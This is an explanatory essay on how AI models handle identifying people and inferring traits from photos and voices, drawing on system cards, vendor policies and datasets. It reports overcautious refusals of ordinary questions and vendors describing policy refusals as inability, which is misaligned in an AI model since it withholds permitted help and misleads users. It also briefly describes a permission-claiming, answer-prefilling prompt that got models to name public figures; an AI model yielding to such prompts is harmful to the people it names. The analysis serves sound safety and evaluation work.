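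### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4V

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, guess their sensitive traits or make ungrounded inferences. The identity rule also covered questions about whether two photographs show the same person. It made no exception for public figures, although OpenAI listed as an open question whether a model should name someone like the mathematician Alan Turing.

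The training examples for ungrounded inference came from red teamers, outside experts who had tried to provoke bad answers. Early versions of the model often produced stereotypes when a tester made it choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about body weight. People reviewed the collected prompts, and OpenAI wanted the model to answer a question about someone's personality type with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

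To test identification, OpenAI used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and photographs of employees to represent less public people. The trained model refused more than 98% of these requests and named nobody correctly. It also refused every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests in either test. That number matters because a model with no failures in 50 requests, for example, could still have a true failure rate of about 6%.

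The model is able to answer these questions but refuses as a matter of policy. OpenAI found that it recognised race, gender and age about equally well across groups, but added refusals for most such questions because a tool can do harm even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

OpenAI also measured the style of the refusals and counted only short ones as correct. For ungrounded inferences, the share in the correct style rose from 7.5% to 50%. Brevity seems a poor goal here, because a user who asks about a stranger's job would learn more from being told that the picture doesn't show it.

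*An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* found that the model refused questions about gender, race and age inconsistently, which clearly lowered its score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning. GQA consists of ordinary questions about everyday photographs, so the refusals made the model less useful. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and described its approach to ungrounded inference as conservative. It hoped that later models could answer questions about people when the risk was low.

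### A finer rule, tested on voices

OpenAI drew finer distinctions a year later for GPT-4o, which also accepts speech. The results in the *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) are for voices and don't show how the model handles photographs, but the same rules could apply to both.

GPT-4o should refuse to identify a speaker from the voice alone. It may answer if the words identify the speaker, as a name badge would in a photograph. It may also identify the source of a famous quotation, so it can name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger says "four score and seven years ago", but it should not name a celebrity heard reading a random sentence.

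OpenAI divided questions about traits in a similar way. The model should give a hedged answer if the audio could plausibly reveal the trait, as with an accent, and refuse if it could not, as with intelligence. OpenAI classed race as an ungrounded inference for voices but as a sensitive trait for images, so the same question can fall into different groups depending on the evidence.

The table gives the percentage of requests that the model handled correctly.

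| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification, should refuse | 83 | 98 |
| Speaker identification, should answer | 70 | 83 |
| Questions about traits | 60 | 84 |

The first two rows together are a much better test than a refusal rate alone, because a model that refused everything would average only 50. Training raised GPT-4o's average from 76.5 to 90.5, so it became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. It still failed 17% of the requests it should have answered but only 2% of those it should have refused, so its remaining errors were mostly overcautious. The last row mixes questions to refuse with questions to answer carefully, so it doesn't show which kind improved.

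### Image scores for later models

OpenAI (2025) published image results for three reasoning models in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. These are the percentages of requests that each model handled safely:

| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, ordinary requests | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Identification, adversarial requests | 77 | 88 | 95 |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 95 | 95 | 99 |
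| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 82 | 81 | 92 |

The models now perform similarly on ordinary requests for a name, but o1 failed almost a quarter of adversarial requests and o3 failed one in twenty. OpenAI doesn't describe the adversarial prompts, but simple ones can work. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 named public figures they had otherwise declined to identify when a prompt claimed permission and dictated the opening words of the answer. This prompt resembles the suffix that made LLaVA-1.5 comply with AdvBench's harmful instructions.

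Unlike the voice tests, these image tests include no requests that the model should answer. A model that refused every question about a person, including a request to read a name badge, would get a perfect score on all four rows.

The image sections of the more recent OpenAI *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe general tests of disallowed requests that combine text and images. They don't score identification or ungrounded inference separately, so they can't show whether Astra is better or worse than o3 at either.

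According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI moved from training the model to refuse disallowed requests outright to training it to give "safe completions", the partial help that *DUAL-Bench* also describes. Training is now based on whether the answer is safe, instead of on classifying the user's intent. OpenAI's examples come from biology and cybersecurity, but the change could also matter for photographs. If the photograph shows a stranger, a safe completion would describe the person and the setting but leave out the name.

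### Different rules at different companies

Anthropic told developers in its 2025 documentation that Claude can't be used to name people in images and will refuse to do so. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* has a similar rule for the company's Nova models that also covers documents and videos. Taken literally, Amazon's wording could stop a model from matching a face in a scanned newspaper to the name in the caption. Neither rule mentions an exception for public figures or gives a refusal rate.

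Both companies list the rule against identifying people among technical limitations, next to weaknesses such as poor spatial reasoning. This makes it hard to tell whether the model can't recognise faces or its developer has trained it not to name people. A user told that the assistant "can't" identify anyone may reasonably conclude that the technology doesn't exist.

Google and Meta have been more permissive in practice. In mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout would name Barack Obama from a photograph, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would not. Comparing these models on a single refusal test would therefore measure their makers' policies more than the quality of their training.

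Open safety datasets contain the same kind of policy choices. VLGuard trains a model to withhold personal details about people in photographs, but to answer a question about what a woman's expression suggests. OpenAI, by contrast, listed inferring emotions from images of people among the questions it had not settled.

### Privacy, stalking and mistaken names

The privacy argument against identifying people in photographs is strongest for those who have not chosen to be public. Someone who photographs a stranger on a train could use the stranger's name to find their address or employer. Refusing all such requests protects the stranger without requiring the assistant to work out why the user is asking, which a photograph and a short prompt seldom reveal.

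OpenAI was also cautious for legal reasons. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that the company said in 2023 that releasing face recognition or analysis could cause legal problems in places that require consent to use biometric data.

How much a refusal protects people depends on whom the model could otherwise identify. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 misused for facial recognition* reports that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people whose photographs were common in its training data, but not people who rarely appear online. Services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, which match a face against images from across the internet, are far more useful to a stalker. A model like GPT-4 that refuses to name faces is mostly withholding the names of well-known people, who have the weakest claim to anonymity.

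Newer assistants may be able to identify someone from details other than the face, which that comparison leaves out. OpenAI trained o3 to crop and transform images and to search the web while it reasons. An assistant with these tools might read a school crest or company logo, search for staff pages, and find the person's name without recognising the face. Refusals trained on questions about faces may not carry over to a search that begins with a logo, just as refusals of written requests failed to carry over to embedding coordinates in the work by Shayegani and colleagues.

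A second danger is that the model may misidentify someone. Suppose users submit 1,000 photographs, 100 of public figures and 900 of private people, to a hypothetical model. It names 90 of the public figures correctly and gives no name for the other 10, but it also mistakes 5% of the private people for someone famous. Of the 135 names it produces, 45 are wrong, or one in three, even though the model seems accurate when tested only on public figures. If the photograph comes from a protest or a crime scene, a wrong name could do serious harm.

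### Blind users, journalists and family albums

The best-documented case for answering such requests comes from blind users. In March 2023, OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, on a feature that describes photographs. Nearly 200 people tested it at first. OpenAI reports that by September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

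Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. They argued that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. For a time, though, the service restricted these descriptions. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it still described surroundings, but that descriptions of people had been switched off and faces were blurred.

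OpenAI decided to work towards letting Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. It said it hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people in future, and it publicly asked whether these users should get special consideration.

A sighted passer-by sees a stranger's hair, clothes and expression but doesn't learn the stranger's name. Equal access for blind users therefore strongly supports describing visible features. It also supports naming friends and famous people, whom a sighted user would recognise, but not strangers, so accepting the argument doesn't mean accepting a general face-recognition service.

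Errors are a particular problem for blind users because they can't check an answer against the picture. One tester complained that the model had confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. If a model misidentified a person just as confidently, the user could trust the wrong person. Be My Eyes lets users switch to a human volunteer, which is a sensible safeguard for identification too.

Other users have ordinary reasons to ask who is in a photograph. A journalist may need to check whether a politician appears in a crowd, and printing the wrong name would be worse than taking longer to identify the person. An assistant could suggest a name for the journalist to confirm, or use the caption and location to narrow the search.

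People who sort their own photographs already know the names and only want the software to group pictures of the same person. OpenAI's 2023 rule would block this too, because it covered questions about whether two photographs show the same person. An exception for labelled photographs that the user supplies would help with family albums and let a blind user recognise friends. It would also help a stalker who has one labelled photograph of their target, so a developer might reasonably limit the exception to contacts who have agreed.

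### Training examples in which only the evidence changes

After choosing a policy, a developer needs training data that teaches the model which evidence it may use. The examples OpenAI describes for ungrounded inference in GPT-4V are refusals. If every training question about a person is paired with a refusal, a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees a face, much as models trained on VLGuard learnt to react to the word "share".

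Matched pairs remove that shortcut. A developer can take one photograph of the conference speaker, make a copy with a readable badge, and ask the same question about both:

| Question | No badge | Badge reads "Ana Ruiz, surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Describe her and the setting, and say that the assistant doesn't name people from their faces | Say that the badge gives her name as Ana Ruiz |
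| What is her job? | Say that the picture doesn't show it, and describe what she is doing | Say that the badge describes her as a surgeon |
| Is she honest? | Say that a photograph can't show this | Give the same answer |

The face and the wording are the same in each row, so neither can predict the answer to the first two questions. Without the third row, the model could learn to answer any question when the picture shows a badge. The answers should attribute the name to the badge, because she might have borrowed it. The developer should also include pictures from which a badge has been edited out, as *ContraSafe-VL* does with dangerous objects, so that the model doesn't learn to use traces of editing as a cue.

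A text test called BBQ uses this kind of contrast. Some of its questions are ambiguous, with no basis for choosing between people, and the rest are unambiguous because they supply the answer. BBQ-V, the source of the stereotype questions in the grounding study, applies the idea to images. In OpenAI's results on the text version, o3 was right on 94% of the ambiguous questions and 93% of the unambiguous ones. The smaller o4-mini scored 82% and 95%, so it was about as good at using evidence but much more likely to guess without any. When these two models guessed, about three in four of their guesses matched the stereotype. o1 guessed less often, but 95% of its guesses matched the stereotype.

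The same pairs also work for preference training, because the answer that gives the name is preferred only when the photo includes the badge.

Scoring these answers takes more care than scoring refusals. "I can't tell who she is from her face, but she is wearing a green jacket and speaking to a large audience" is a good answer to a blind user, but phrase matching could count it as a refusal. A judge would do better to check separately whether the answer names someone from the face, whether it guesses at an unseen trait, and whether it describes what the picture shows.

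An exception for public figures is the hardest rule to teach. Two photographs may differ only in whose face they show, so the model has to recognise the face before it can decide whether the policy allows it to name the person. The boundary is also vague, since a local councillor or someone in a widely shared video may be well known to some people and unknown to everyone else. A developer who wants the exception needs a definition of a public figure that annotators can apply consistently. The training data also needs many borderline cases on both sides of that definition, because examples of presidents and film stars alone would not teach the model where the boundary lies.
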